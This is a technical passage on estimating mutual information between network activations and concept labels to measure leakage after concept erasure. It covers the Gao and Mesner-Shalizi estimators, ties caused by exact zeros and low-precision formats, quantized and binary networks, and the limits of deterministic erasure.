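Moon and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian classes cut off at the edges of a cube, in 4, 6 and 9 dimensions, with 200 trials per setting. These tests used three classes with probabilities 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. A further test in six dimensions used six classes, the rarest with probability 0.05. The weighted combination had a lower mean squared error than a single kernel estimate, and its advantage grew with the sample size and the dimension. The tests estimated a Rényi version of mutual information, which is a different quantity from I(X;Z), and did not include the Ross estimator. In the standard implementation, computing time grows with the square of the sample size.

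## The Gao estimator for activations that are partly discrete

ReLU activations are discrete-continuous mixtures, meaning that they have a nonzero probability of being exactly zero and otherwise vary continuously. The features of sparse autoencoders are also mixtures of this kind. These networks rewrite a model's activations as combinations of many features, most of which are exactly zero for any one input. The Ross estimator can fail badly on both kinds of data because the zeros repeat across inputs.

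### What exact zeros do to the Ross formula

Suppose 1,000 samples fall into two classes of 500, and a ReLU activation is zero for 300 samples in each class. For the other 200 samples in each class, the activation lies between 1 and 2 in class 0 and between 3 and 4 in class 1. A zero carries no information about the class, but a positive value identifies it, so the true mutual information is 0.4 × ln 2 = 0.277 nats.

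With k = 3, the third same-class neighbour of a zero is another zero, at distance 0. The formula then counts all the samples within that distance, which are the 599 other zeros. The term is

ψ(1000) − ψ(500) + ψ(3) − ψ(599) = −4.78 nats.

The right value is 0, because zeros are equally common in both classes. The formula compares three neighbours in the class with 599 in the full sample, although the class has 299 neighbours at the same point. The estimate averaged over all 1,000 samples is −2.59 nats. A program that clips negative values to 0 would report no leakage.

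The estimate can also be too high. Some programs count only the samples strictly closer than the k-th neighbour, then add one. Without ties this gives the same answer. But when the k-th neighbour is at distance 0, no sample is strictly closer, so the count is one and each zero activation contributes +2.19 nats. The estimate becomes 1.59 nats, more than twice the label entropy.

Erasure can change whether these ties exist. If the eraser edits the inputs to a ReLU, the outputs still contain exact zeros. If LEACE edits the outputs, it subtracts a weighted sum of all the layer's activations from each activation. The former zeros become slightly different values, and most ties disappear. The Ross estimate could then be clipped to zero before erasure but accurate afterwards, which would make the eraser seem to have added information.

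### Breaking ties with noise

A common remedy is to add a little random noise to every activation, as scikit-learn does. In the example, the noise turns the 600 zeros into 600 distinct, closely spaced values. The third same-class neighbour of a zero is then one of several nearby samples, about half of which belong to the other class. The average term for a zero is within 0.001 nats of the correct value, and the whole estimate averages 0.277 nats.

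The noise must be much smaller than the gaps between values that differ in meaning, because blurring those gaps destroys information. It must also be large enough not to be lost to rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 10⁻¹⁰ to an activation of 1 leaves it unchanged, so ties at that value would remain.

Even well-chosen noise makes the estimate less precise, because it puts the tied samples in a random order. With k = 3 and two equally common classes, each tied sample's term has a standard deviation of about 0.42 nats. If the terms were independent, the average over 10,000 samples would have a standard deviation of about 0.004 nats.

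That much scatter can obscure leaks through some sparse features. Suppose a feature is active for 1% of samples, all in class 1, and the classes are equally common. Its mutual information with the class is only 0.007 nats, less than twice the scatter. A table of class against whether the feature is active would still reveal the leak easily, because its 5% significance threshold with 10,000 samples is 0.0002 nats.

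For a single atom at zero, an analyst can combine counting with a nearest-neighbour estimate:

I(X;Z) = I(S;Z) + P(X ≠ 0) × I(X;Z | X ≠ 0),

where S records whether the activation is zero. The plug-in formula estimates the first part, and the Ross formula estimates the second from the nonzero samples alone. A histogram can make the same separation by giving the atom its own bin, while ordinary or adaptive bins cover the remaining values.

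### The algorithm

Gao and colleagues devised an estimator that finds the atoms itself. It extends the estimator of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, known as KSG, which compares neighbour counts for a pair of continuous variables. Written for activations and labels, the steps for each sample are as follows:

1. Measure its distance to every other sample. This is the larger of the distance between their activations and the distance between their labels, which must be coded as numbers.
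2. Find the k-th smallest of these distances, ρ.
3. If ρ = 0, set k̃ to the number of other samples at distance zero. Otherwise set k̃ = k.
4. Count the other samples whose activations lie within ρ, including those exactly at ρ. Call this number n_x. Count the labels in the same way to get n_z.
5. Compute ψ(k̃) + ln N − ln(n_x + 1) − ln(n_z + 1).

The estimate is an average of one term per sample. Each term approximates the logarithm of the Radon–Nikodym derivative at that sample, so the method does not need the activation's entropy.

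Replacing k by k̃ solves the problem of the zeros. In the example, a zero in class 0 has 299 exact duplicates with the same label, 599 with the same activation, and 499 other samples in its class. Its term is

ψ(299) + ln 1000 − ln 600 − ln 500 = −0.005 nats,

close to the correct value of 0. The distance ρ also tells the algorithm whether a sample belongs to an atom, so the analyst does not have to list the atoms in advance.

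The method also applies to a vector of activations. For two ReLU units, for example, the distribution can have an atom where both activations are zero, two half-lines where only one is zero, and a region where both are positive. Only samples at the atom have exact duplicates. In a wide layer, few samples may match in every unit, even if most individual activations are zero.

### Older estimators as special cases

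Gao and colleagues show that the algorithm reduces to three earlier methods:

- If both variables are discrete, nearly every sample has at least k duplicates, and the estimate is close to the plug-in estimate.
- If both are continuous, no sample has a duplicate, and the method is KSG.
- If the label is discrete and the activation is a single continuous number, the k nearest neighbours all have the sample's own label once the data set is large enough, and the method becomes the Ross estimator.

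The third reduction is only approximate for small k. If m samples lie within the neighbourhood, the printed formula uses ln(m + 1) where Ross uses ψ(m). The difference is about 1.5/m, and for a continuous activation m does not grow with the sample size unless k does. The table shows the effect on the average estimate for two equally common classes in a large sample.

| k | Estimate when the true value is 0 | Estimate when the true value is 0.693 |
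|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.275 | 0.230 |
| 10 | −0.078 | 0.547 |
| 100 | −0.008 | 0.678 |

With k = 3, the formula underestimates a complete leak by two-thirds. The error disappears if a program uses digamma functions throughout and, when ρ is positive, counts only samples strictly closer than ρ, as the original KSG estimator does. For a continuous activation with well-separated labels, this version is identical to Ross's estimator. Programs described as the Gao estimator may use either version. Running a program on shuffled labels can show which one it uses, because only the logarithmic version averages well below zero for a continuous activation.

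### The consistency theorem

Gao and colleagues proved that the expected estimate converges to I(X;Z) under three conditions:

- k grows with the sample, but slowly enough that k ln N / N goes to zero.
- The number of distinct atoms of the pair (activation, label) is finite.
- The average absolute value of the log derivative is finite.

A second theorem shows that the variance also goes to zero if (k ln N)²/N does. Together, the two theorems imply that the expected squared error goes to zero.

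A concept label makes the last two conditions easy to meet. A ReLU activation with one atom, paired with K labels, has at most K joint atoms, and the average absolute log derivative is finite because I(X;Z) cannot exceed the label entropy. The first condition and the variance condition restrict k, and both hold if k grows as the cube root of N. Growth as the square root of N works for the estimator of Bulinski and Kozhevin but is too fast for the variance theorem.

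The proof handles atoms and continuous points separately. At an atom with positive probability, the chance of finding fewer than k duplicates falls almost exponentially with N. The algorithm therefore almost always detects the atom, and the three counts in its formula, each divided by N, converge to the true probabilities.

At a continuous point, exact duplicates have probability zero, so k̃ = k. The probability inside the neighbourhood then has the known distribution that underlies the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimate. As the sample grows, the neighbourhood shrinks, and the ratio of the joint probability to the product of the separate probabilities approaches the derivative. The derivative is zero on a third set of points, but samples fall there with probability zero.

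For continuous points, the proof's bound on the error contains terms proportional to 1/(k + 1), so k has to grow. KSG converges with a fixed k, but the printed formula does not do so for a continuous activation and a concept label, because the errors in the table above remain however large the sample becomes. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so an analyst cannot use it to work out how many samples are enough.

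### Experiments with known answers

Gao and colleagues tested the estimator on four kinds of simulated data, comparing it with fixed and adaptive partitioning, KSG, and KSG after adding Gaussian noise to every sample.

| Experiment | Data | True value (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| I | Half the pairs are Gaussian with correlation 0.9. The others have both values at ±1, with equal signs 90% of the time. | 1.292 |
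| II | One variable takes the values 0 to 4 with equal probability. The other is uniform over an interval of length 2 starting at that value. | 1.055 |
| III | Two or three independent copies of experiment II, with discrete and continuous variables on both sides. | 2.110 or 3.165 |
| IV | One variable is exponential with mean 1. The other is a Poisson count with that mean, replaced by zero with probability 0 or 15%. | 0.301 or 0.230 |

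The value for experiment I follows from a formula in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026). More than half of that value, ln 2 = 0.693 nats, arises because either variable is enough to tell whether the pair came from the Gaussian or the discrete half. In this experiment, only the new estimator's error fell as the sample grew. The repeated points caused errors in the KSG estimates, and adding noise barely helped.

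Experiment II, which has a five-valued label and a continuous activation, is the closest to concept leakage. The overlap between neighbouring intervals reduces the mutual information from ln 5 to ln 5 − 0.8 ln 2 = 1.055 nats. The new estimator was more accurate than partitioning or added noise. Because the activation has no atoms, the new estimator coincides with KSG and had no advantage over it.

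In experiment III, fixed partitioning did very badly because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With three copies, KSG with added noise had a smaller error than the new estimator, but that error changed substantially when the noise's standard deviation was changed from 0.5 to 0.7. The discrete values are only 1 apart, so noise of this size blurs them together, unlike the tiny noise used to break ties.

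The new estimator did best on experiment IV with 15% added zeros, but the paper's true value for that test, 0.85 × 0.3012 = 0.256 nats, is too high. It would be correct if an observer could tell added zeros from genuine Poisson zeros, but they look the same, so the true value is 0.230 nats. An estimator that returned exactly 0.230 would have a squared error of 0.0007 against the paper's value, so small differences between methods in this test are weak evidence about which is more accurate.

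A further test measured how well the estimates could pick out relevant features. It used 20 independent exponential variables, five of which determined the outcome. The observed features were Poisson counts with 15% of the values replaced by zero, and the observed outcome was similarly noisy. Ranking features by the new estimate separated relevant from irrelevant ones better than ranking them by partitioning or either version of KSG.

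The estimator also did best at reconstructing a simulated network of 20 genes from 660 measurements, after Gao and colleagues set some values to zero to imitate failed readings. Both tests depend only on ranking, so they provide little evidence of accuracy in nats. The true value was at least 0.23 nats in all four experiments with known answers, but the leakage after a good erasure should be much smaller.

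### Labels coded as 0 and 1

Because the algorithm measures activations and labels with a shared distance, the numbers used to code the labels affect the estimate. Suppose an analyst codes two classes as 0 and 1, and the distance from a typical activation to its k-th nearest neighbour is greater than 1. The nearest neighbours are then the samples with the closest activations, whatever their labels, and ρ exceeds 1.

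Every label now lies within ρ, so n_z + 1 = N and the label count cancels against ln N. Exactly k activations lie within ρ, and the term becomes

ψ(k) − ln(k + 1).

For k = 3 this is −0.46 nats for every sample, whatever the true leakage, and clipping raises it to zero. The estimate would be zero both before and after erasure, so even an eraser that did nothing would appear to have removed all information about the concept.

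Rescaling an activation can trigger this. Multiplying the two-uniforms activation by 1,000 leaves its mutual information at 0.216 nats, but with 200 samples, almost every sample's third-nearest neighbour is then more than 1 away. Whole layers are especially prone to this problem because distances grow with the number of units. In the layer of 768 Gaussian activations described earlier, even two samples from the tighter class are typically about 39 apart. The problem did not affect experiment II, where the discrete values were also 1 apart but neighbouring samples were much closer.

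The remedy is to spread the label codes so that two different labels are always farther apart than any two activations. If the largest distance between activations is 50, codes of 0 and 100 work for two classes, and codes of 0, 100 and 200 work for three. Each sample's k nearest neighbours then share its label, as long as every class has more than k samples. To check the coding, the analyst can confirm that n_z + 1 equals the size of the sample's class for every sample. Searching for neighbours within each class, as Ross's method does, gives the same result without codes.

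This error does not affect exact zeros with at least k duplicates in the same class, because their ρ is zero. If an activation has many zeros, the average can therefore look plausible even when the term for every nonzero sample is wrong.

### Mesner and Shalizi's repairs

Mesner and Shalizi (2019), in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*, changed the algorithm in two ways that matter for activations. The first change deals with ties at a positive distance. The Gao algorithm sets k̃ = k whenever ρ is positive, even if many samples are tied at that distance. But n_x and n_z count all the tied samples, so the term is too low.

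ReLU activations produce such ties just above zero. If an activation of 0.01 has fewer than three same-class neighbours closer than the zeros, its third neighbour is a zero, and every other zero is tied with it at a distance of 0.01. With 600 zeros among 1,000 samples, n_x is at least 600 while k̃ stays at 3, so the term is again about −4.8 nats.

If the positive activations start right at zero, this happens to about k/2 samples in each class. With two classes, about three samples lower the average by 0.014 nats when k = 3, and about 100 samples lower it by roughly 0.1 nats when k = 100. Raising k therefore increases this error while reducing the error from the logarithms. Mesner and Shalizi avoid this error by setting k̃ to the number of samples at or within ρ in every case.

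Their second change uses digamma functions when k̃ = k and logarithms when ties make k̃ larger, without adding one to the counts in either case. This removes most of the error at small k. The table compares the methods on the original 1,000-sample example, where the label codes are well separated and the true value is 0.277 nats.

| Method | Estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ross, k = 3, counting samples at or within the distance | −2.59 |
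| Ross, k = 3, counting closer samples and adding one | 1.59 |
| Ross, k = 3, after adding tiny noise | 0.277 on average |
| Gao and colleagues, printed formula, k = 3 | 0.089 |
| Gao and colleagues, printed formula, k = 100 | 0.268 |
| Mesner and Shalizi, k = 3 | 0.278 |

For categorical labels, Mesner and Shalizi set the distance to 0 if two labels match and 1 if they differ, so part of speech 1 is no closer to part of speech 2 than to part of speech 18. The scaling trap remains, because 1 may still be small compared with the distances between activations. When it is, their formula returns about 1/N, or 0.001 nats for 1,000 samples, which is even easier to mistake for successful erasure than −0.46. Their program also clips negative averages by default.

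Their consistency theorem replaces some of the earlier conditions. It allows infinitely many atoms, as long as they are countable and not dense in any region. It also requires the derivative to be bounded, which is always true when every value of the concept label has positive probability. As before, k must grow while k/N goes to zero.

They also bound how far an estimate is likely to be from its average, but the bound is too loose to use. With 10,000 samples and k = 7, it allows deviations of more than 60 nats at 95% confidence. The distribution of the estimate is otherwise unknown, so the practical test is still to compare the estimate with those from shuffled labels.

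The estimator also handles conditional mutual information, the information that two variables share once a third is known. Rahimzamani, Asnani, Viswanath and Kannan had already extended the Gao method to this case. Conditional information matters for erasure because a concept can remain detectable within subgroups, as the chest tubes did among patients with the same diagnosis. If there are only a few large subgroups, an analyst can estimate the leakage in each and take the weighted average. The conditional estimator is useful when the third variable is continuous or has many values, although Mesner and Shalizi prove that its estimate shrinks towards zero as the number of conditioning variables grows.

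They compared it with an estimator for continuous data and two versions of the extended Gao method, using 100 simulated data sets at each sample size from 100 to 1,000, and reported that it was more accurate at every size. Two of the four simulations clearly support this, one with zero conditional information and one with only discrete variables. The stated true values for the other two appear to be wrong, and if so, an estimator that came close to them would have been inaccurate. One is given as 0.405 nats, where three equally likely discrete values would give 0.637, and the other as 0.744, where the mixture formula gives 1.045.

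### Mixtures in the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Foresti and colleagues, released in July 2026, generalises experiments I and II so that a tester can vary the proportions, the correlation and the number of discrete values. It uses a rule for mixtures. If each variable alone reveals which component a pair came from, the total mutual information is the weighted average of the mutual information within each component, plus the entropy of the component weights. A concept label does not usually reveal whether an activation is at its atom, so the rule does not apply to leakage. The true value can be calculated by splitting the activations into zero and nonzero.

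Foresti and colleagues tested estimators including KSG and several neural methods, but not the Gao estimator. Their test closest to the discrete-label case rounds a Gaussian variable to a limited number of levels, then estimates the information between the original and rounded values. The mean error of KSG rose from 2.23 nats with k = 1 to 3.63 with k = 20, and at every k it was higher than on the five continuous distributions. A weighted version of the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimate had errors of 4.84 to 4.97 nats. The true values ranged from 0 to 10 nats and averaged 5, so these errors were barely smaller than those from estimating zero every time.

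These errors overstate how hard it is to estimate mutual information with a concept label. A binary label carries at most 0.693 nats, and a discrete variable would need more than 22,000 values to carry 10. The preference for k = 1 also comes from strongly dependent data, where neighbourhoods have to be tiny.

In a more realistic test, Foresti and colleagues paired images of the same class and estimated the mutual information between their 16-dimensional embeddings, which shared only the class. KSG came within 0.01 nats of the true value at every level tested from 0 to 2.3 nats. With 512-dimensional embeddings, it did not finish within the time limit. The network that produced the embeddings had learned to separate the classes, so the accurate results are only weak evidence that KSG can measure the faint overlap that remains after erasure.

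### A pretrained estimator

*ALICE* (Franzese, Rossi and Michiardi, 2026) replaces neighbour counts with a neural network trained once on simulated continuous data. The network estimates mutual information for a new data set without further training, using some of the samples as context.

For a discrete label, ALICE uses the form of mutual information that averages the divergence of each class from the whole. It mixes each activation vector x with Gaussian noise ε to give x_t = (1 − t)x + tε, where t runs from 0 (the data) to 1 (pure noise). The network predicts the velocity at each noisy point, which is the average of x − ε over all the ways of arriving there. The divergence of class z from the whole is

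D_z = ∫ ((1 − t)/t) × E‖v(x_t | z) − v(x_t)‖² dt,

with t running from 0 to 1 and the average taken over samples of class z. If the class has the same distribution as the whole, the two velocities agree everywhere and D_z is zero. The leakage estimate is the average of D_z weighted by class frequency.

The method never adds noise to the label. The network takes samples with their true labels to obtain the velocity within a class, and samples with shuffled labels, which carry no information, to obtain the overall velocity. The problem with coding labels as 0 and 1 does not arise, because the method does not measure distances between labels and activations.

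Errors in the predicted velocities do not cancel, however, because the formula squares the difference between the velocities. The estimate is never negative, so any error pushes it above zero on a perfectly erased representation. The factor (1 − t)/t also magnifies errors near t = 0, where there is too little noise to smooth out an atom.

On 40 continuous test problems, the larger ALICE model had a mean error of 0.092 nats with 1,000 samples and 0.060 with 10,000. This was the lowest error of the methods compared, but it is still as large as many leaks of interest. The test problems contained no discrete labels or atoms, and the training data had at most 100 coordinates, far fewer than most language-model layers.

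Franzese and colleagues applied ALICE to real data with discrete labels. In one case, the label was whether a stretch of DNA was a promoter, a region that controls a gene. The estimates peaked where biologists expect a known promoter motif. A second, smaller peak appeared where the cell starts copying the gene, which is the site of another known motif. The estimates stayed near zero before the first motif and after the second, which is evidence that ALICE can locate information.

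In another case, the label was one of 11 doses of a signalling protein, and the continuous variable was a cell's response over 40 images. They estimated the channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any choice of dose frequencies could give. The estimate was 1.34 bits for the first nine images but only about 1.05 bits for all 40, a difference of about 0.2 nats. Extra images cannot reduce the true capacity, so at least one of these estimates is wrong.

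## Quantized activations: number formats, 8-bit networks and binary networks

Computers store each activation in a limited number of bits, so representations are never continuous in practice. When a deployed network passes on 8-bit activations, the leakage is the information in those 8-bit values. But if the network passes on more precise activations and the analyst saved only a coarser copy, the rounding is a measurement error that can hide leakage but not create it.

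### Rounding by the system and by the analyst

Suppose a layer's activations range from −100 to 100 because of one very large unit, and an 8-bit format covers that range in 255 equal steps of 0.784. The earlier two-uniforms activation stays within [−2, 2], so it takes only seven different values after rounding, and its mutual information with the class falls from 0.216 to 0.171 nats. The correct answer is 0.171 if the network itself outputs the rounded values, and 0.216 if only the saved file contains them. In the first case, an analyst who measured the activation before rounding would overstate the leakage.

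The system's own rounding can depend on the software that runs the model. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, compared vLLM, a program for generating text quickly, with Hugging Face Transformers, which researchers often use for training. Given the same weights and the same 16-bit format, one program may round an intermediate result that the other keeps in 32 bits. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two programs' token probabilities differed by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.00065 nats per token. Making both programs round at the same places in three parts of the network removed a quarter of this difference. The study did not measure concept leakage, but an analyst who wants to measure the leakage of a deployed system should record activations from the software that will run it.

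A model described as 4-bit may have only its weights rounded, which does not restrict its activations to 16 values. The analyst may also round activations much more coarsely than the system does. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, sorted half-precision activations from a small language model into eight equal-count bins to estimate the mutual information between pairs of units. With 200 prompts, the leading error term of such an estimate is 49/400 ≈ 0.12 nats, so the binning probably affected the results far more than the number format did.

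### How finely bfloat16 divides the number line

*ZipServ* (2026) describes bfloat16 as the de facto standard precision for running language models. The format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Seven fraction bits distinguish 2⁷ = 128 values from 1 up to, but not including, 2, in steps of 0.0078. Another 128 values cover the range from 2 to 4, and 128 more cover 4 to 8 in steps of 0.03125. Numbers between 2^(k−1) and 2^k are 2^(k−p) apart, where p is the number of significant bits. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) gives p as 8 for bfloat16, counting a leading bit that the format does not store, and as 11 for FP16, the older 16-bit format.

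Rounding to bfloat16 changes a number by at most about 0.4%. According to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), FP16 errors are about eight times smaller, as long as the values stay within its narrower range. A common 8-bit floating-point format has only three fraction bits, so its errors can reach about 6%.

Relative errors of this size usually destroy little information. Rounding the two-uniforms activation to bfloat16 removes less than 0.001 of its 0.216 nats, because only the values next to −1 and 1 mix regions with different label proportions. The loss can be large if an activation varies slightly around a large mean. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16 values are 1 apart, so an activation with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 0.5 takes only about three values. If the network computes in higher precision, the analyst can avoid this loss by subtracting the mean before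 saving the activations.

### Ties in single units and in long vectors

Ties are a bigger problem for single-unit estimates than the information lost to rounding. Suppose an activation is spread evenly over the 128 bfloat16 values from 4 up to 8 and is unrelated to two equally common classes. With 10,000 samples, about 78 share each value, so the Ross formula fails as it does for exact zeros. The true mutual information is zero, but with k = 3 the formula gives −2.73 nats, or 2.19 nats in programs that count only strictly closer samples and add one.

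A smaller sample has fewer ties, but with 200 samples the average estimate is still about −0.26 nats. As with exact zeros, adding tiny noise or using the Gao estimator prevents the large errors. Because there are only 128 possible values, the analyst can also give each one its own bin. The plug-in estimate from 10,000 samples is then too high by about 127/20,000 = 0.006 nats.

Long vectors rarely tie because two samples must agree in every unit. If the units are independent and each behaves like the one above, the expected number of tied pairs among 10,000 samples is about 390,000 for vectors of one unit, 3,000 for two, 24 for three and 0.2 for four.

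In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) searched up to 100,000 texts for pairs with identical last-token hidden states in Llama and Qwen language models running in bfloat16. He found none in any layer, even after rounding the stored activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 identical pairs in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, mostly in the deeper layers.

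He also derived a sufficient, but not necessary, condition for rounding to create no ties. With a step of δ, each coordinate moves by at most δ/2, so a vector of d coordinates moves by at most δ√d/2. Two vectors can approach each other by at most δ√d, so they stay distinct if δ < m/√d, where m is the smallest distance between any two vectors before rounding. For the Llama model, d is 4,096, so the condition requires a step smaller than 1/64 of the smallest distance.

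Distinct vectors can still give tied distances if the analyst computes them in bfloat16. In a layer of 768 units like the one above, distances between samples average about 45, with a standard deviation of about 1. Between 32 and 64, bfloat16 numbers are 0.25 apart, so nearly all the distances would round to one of a few dozen values. Converting the stored vectors to 32-bit numbers before computing distances avoids these ties, though it doesn't restore the digits lost in the original rounding.

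Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, measured the same effect in search systems, which rank documents by a relevance score. When they computed the scores in bfloat16, so many documents tied that one model's ranking quality could vary by 25.6 points out of 100, depending on how the program ordered the ties. For two other models, which compared long embedding vectors, the ranges were 1.9 and 4.6 points. Computing only the final comparison in 32 bits reduced both ranges to zero, although the vectors still came from bfloat16 models. With the same change, the first model, whose score depends on just two numbers per document, still had a range of 1.1 points.

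### Exact information in 8-bit networks

Lorenzen and colleagues made use of system rounding in the dispute over whether networks compress their inputs during training. They trained networks that round their own activations, so that the true information would be finite and computable by counting. The method has three steps:

1. During each pass through the data, record the smallest and largest activation in every layer.
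2. After each layer's activation function, round every activation to the nearest of 256 evenly spaced values in that range, and pass only the rounded value to the next layer.
3. Compute the mutual information from counts of each layer's lists of rounded values, as the original experiment did with lists of bins.

The networks were trained with this rounding, but the weight updates were calculated without it. Rounding the activations only after training would have been the same as binning them with 256 bins, while the network still used the finer values.

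Lorenzen and colleagues first repeated the original task, with its 4,096 input patterns, for 50 tanh and 50 ReLU networks. When they used 30 bins to estimate information in ordinary tanh networks, every layer distinguishable in the plot seemed to gain information and then compress. In the exact calculation, the only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in the tanh networks. The output layers of both kinds of network also compressed, and the other tanh layers stayed close to the maximum throughout. With 30 bins on ordinary ReLU networks, the estimated label information rose from one layer to a later one, which is impossible for the true value.

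Networks with 4-bit activations gave curves much like the original binned ones but fitted the data less well, which suggests that coarse binning had discarded detail that the ordinary networks were using. Networks with 32-bit activations lost almost no information between layers.

They also trained 20 networks to recognise handwritten digits through layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 ReLU units. These networks were about 90% accurate, and their information values rose and then fell slightly. Networks with wider layers or convolutions were more accurate, but the information values for most of their layers stayed near the maximum even with 8-bit activations, because eight bits per unit are enough to give nearly every image its own symbol unless the layer is extremely narrow.

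"Exact" here means exact for the data set. The 4,096 patterns are the whole population, but the 70,000 digit images are only a sample of possible handwriting. The two-unit layer has 256² = 65,536 possible symbols, about one per image. If the images were spread evenly over these symbols and the symbols were unrelated to the digits, counting would still give about 1.8 nats of label information out of a possible 2.3. The same calculation on an erased 8-bit layer would be exact for the saved samples but could greatly overstate the leakage on new ones.

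Nothnagel and Geiger criticise the 8-bit study for using too few samples. A layer of eight 8-bit units has about 10¹⁹ possible symbols, and by their calculation a reliable entropy estimate would need about 10³⁵ samples. The objection applies to the digit images but not to the original task, which involves no sampling error. Information close to the maximum is therefore a sign of too few samples for the digit images, but a correct result for the original task.

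### Binary networks

With binary activations, a layer of D units has only 2^D possible symbols, so counting is feasible for narrow layers. Nothnagel and Geiger tested this on simulated data, drawing 1,000 samples of D independent binary units, with D from 1 to 20, and averaging the plug-in entropy over 20 repetitions. The true entropy grows in proportion to D, but the estimate fell visibly below it from seven or eight units onward. It levelled off at log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits, or 6.91 nats, because each sample then had a unique pattern.

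As with bins, too few samples make the entropy estimate too low but the leakage estimate too high. Suppose the units are equally likely to be on or off and are unrelated to a balanced binary label. With 1,000 samples, the plug-in estimate of I(X;Z) averages 0.016 nats for 5 units, 0.155 for 8 and 0.44 for 10. Even with binary activations, a whole-layer estimate is therefore reliable only if the layer is very narrow or the sample very large.

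The study also shows that the two kinds of rounding can give opposite results at the same stage of training. In the binary networks that Nothnagel and Geiger plotted, input information was highest after the first pass through the data, whereas in binned real-valued networks it starts low and rises. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that small random initial weights produce random on-off patterns in a binary network, but produce small activations that fall into a few bins in a real-valued network.

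Rounding activations can discard a great deal of information. In one digit classifier with 96.8% accuracy, the last hidden layer had ten binary units, but its entropy ended only slightly above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger take this as a sign that the layer had mostly collapsed to one pattern per digit. A layer with exactly one pattern per digit would carry information about another concept, such as the writer's age, only to the extent that the concept is associated with the digit.

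### Whether a deterministic network can remove a concept

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, argue that networks without rounding or randomness have trouble removing a concept at all. They study fair representation learning, in which a network learns a representation that is useful for a task but uninformative about a sensitive attribute such as gender. They prove a theorem for deterministic networks with one-to-one activation functions such as tanh. If every layer maps different inputs to different representations, it is still possible in principle to tell the inputs apart, so every layer has the same mutual information with the sensitive attribute as the input does.

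Cerrato and colleagues list several cases where the theorem does not apply. A ReLU sends all negative values to zero, so it is not one-to-one. Low-precision activations can merge different inputs, and a network that adds random noise does not have a fixed output for each input. They also note that predictability can change even when the information stays constant, because a network can push the groups so close together that no practical classifier separates them.

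To test whether the theorem matters in practice, they trained eight methods on six data sets about people, including criminal defendants, credit applicants and US census respondents. They varied the weight on fairness in 11 steps from 0 to 1. For each trained network, they then used an automated search over many kinds of predictor to try to recover the sensitive attribute from the second-to-last layer. The experiments took about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 runs of the automated search.

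With a high weight on fairness, the search did little better than chance on the four methods that used randomness or coarse rounding. On the four deterministic methods without rounding, it stayed well above chance at many or all settings. The BinaryMI method uses units that switch on and off at random. A second version, which replaces the random switching with fixed rounding, also approached chance, which suggests that randomness was not essential.

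The experiments also showed that fair predictions are weak evidence that a network has erased the sensitive attribute from its representation. On the criminal-justice data, a network trained against an adversary (a second network that tries to recover the attribute) made comparatively fair predictions, but its representation still revealed the attribute.

This is good evidence that the four deterministic methods leak, but weaker evidence that the theorem is the reason. The methods differ in more than rounding. For example, BinaryMI computes the mutual information directly and trains to reduce it, whereas the adversarial method relies on a second network that may be too weak. The theorem does not cover ReLU, yet a ReLU version of the adversarial method did not consistently remove the information either. Poor training objectives could explain both failures.

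### How far the argument reaches for linear erasure

None of the eight methods was a closed-form linear eraser such as LEACE. The most similar method, NVP, trains an invertible network to gather the sensitive information into one variable, then sets that variable to zero. Its representations leaked sensitive information on all six data sets.

The theorem does not rule out linear erasure for continuous inputs. LEACE deletes directions, so it merges all points that differ only along those directions. Suppose two equally common classes are Gaussian with unit variance and means of −1 and 1 along one direction, and all other directions are independent of both that direction and the class. Erasure reduces the mutual information from 0.337 nats to zero, even though the eraser is deterministic and involves no rounding. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that each layer is one-to-one, which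 a layer narrower than its input cannot be over a whole continuous space.

Text is different because a model with a maximum input length accepts only a finite number of prompts. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that language models with smooth activation functions almost surely give every prompt a different hidden state at the last token. They compared the hidden states of about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no identical pair. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits did not change this.

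As with any finite data set, linear erasure is very unlikely to make two of these states coincide, so in exact arithmetic the erased state still identifies the prompt. If every biography in the population contains a pronoun that reveals the person's gender, I(X;Z) equals the full label entropy before and after linear erasure.

Storing the states in bfloat16 changes little, because a vector of 768 units still has 12,288 bits, enough to encode more than 700 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000.

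So for text, a leakage estimate near zero means that the classes overlap at the resolution the sample allows, which is often what matters for a classifier trained on a similar amount of data. It can't mean that the information is gone in the strict sense.

It matters less for someone who has the model itself. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered the exact text of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. Their algorithm tries candidate tokens at each position in turn and keeps the one whose hidden state matches the observed state. They did not test it on erased states, but someone who also knew the eraser could apply it to each candidate's state before comparing. The match should still succeed unless erasure makes two candidates' states almost identical. It would then be easy to read the gender from the recovered text. The attack needs the hidden state at every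 position and would be much harder with only the last one.

Coarse rounding or noise built into the system can lower the true leakage, but rounding does not reliably erase a concept. For example, keeping only the signs removes all the class information from the two-uniforms activation but none from the exclusive-or pair.

Rounding can partly undo linear erasure. Suppose that after erasure an activation is always 5.01 in class 0, and is 5.00 or 5.02 with equal probability in class 1. Both means are 5.01, as mean-matching erasure requires. The nearest bfloat16 values are 5.00 and 5.03125, so 5.01 becomes 5.00 and 5.02 becomes 5.03125. The class means become 5.000 and 5.016, and a linear predictor can now use the difference, even though the mutual information has fallen from 0.693 to 0.216 nats. Rounding can separate two equal class means by at most one step, but the analyst should still check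 the means on the values that the system passes on.

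## Rare concepts and class imbalance

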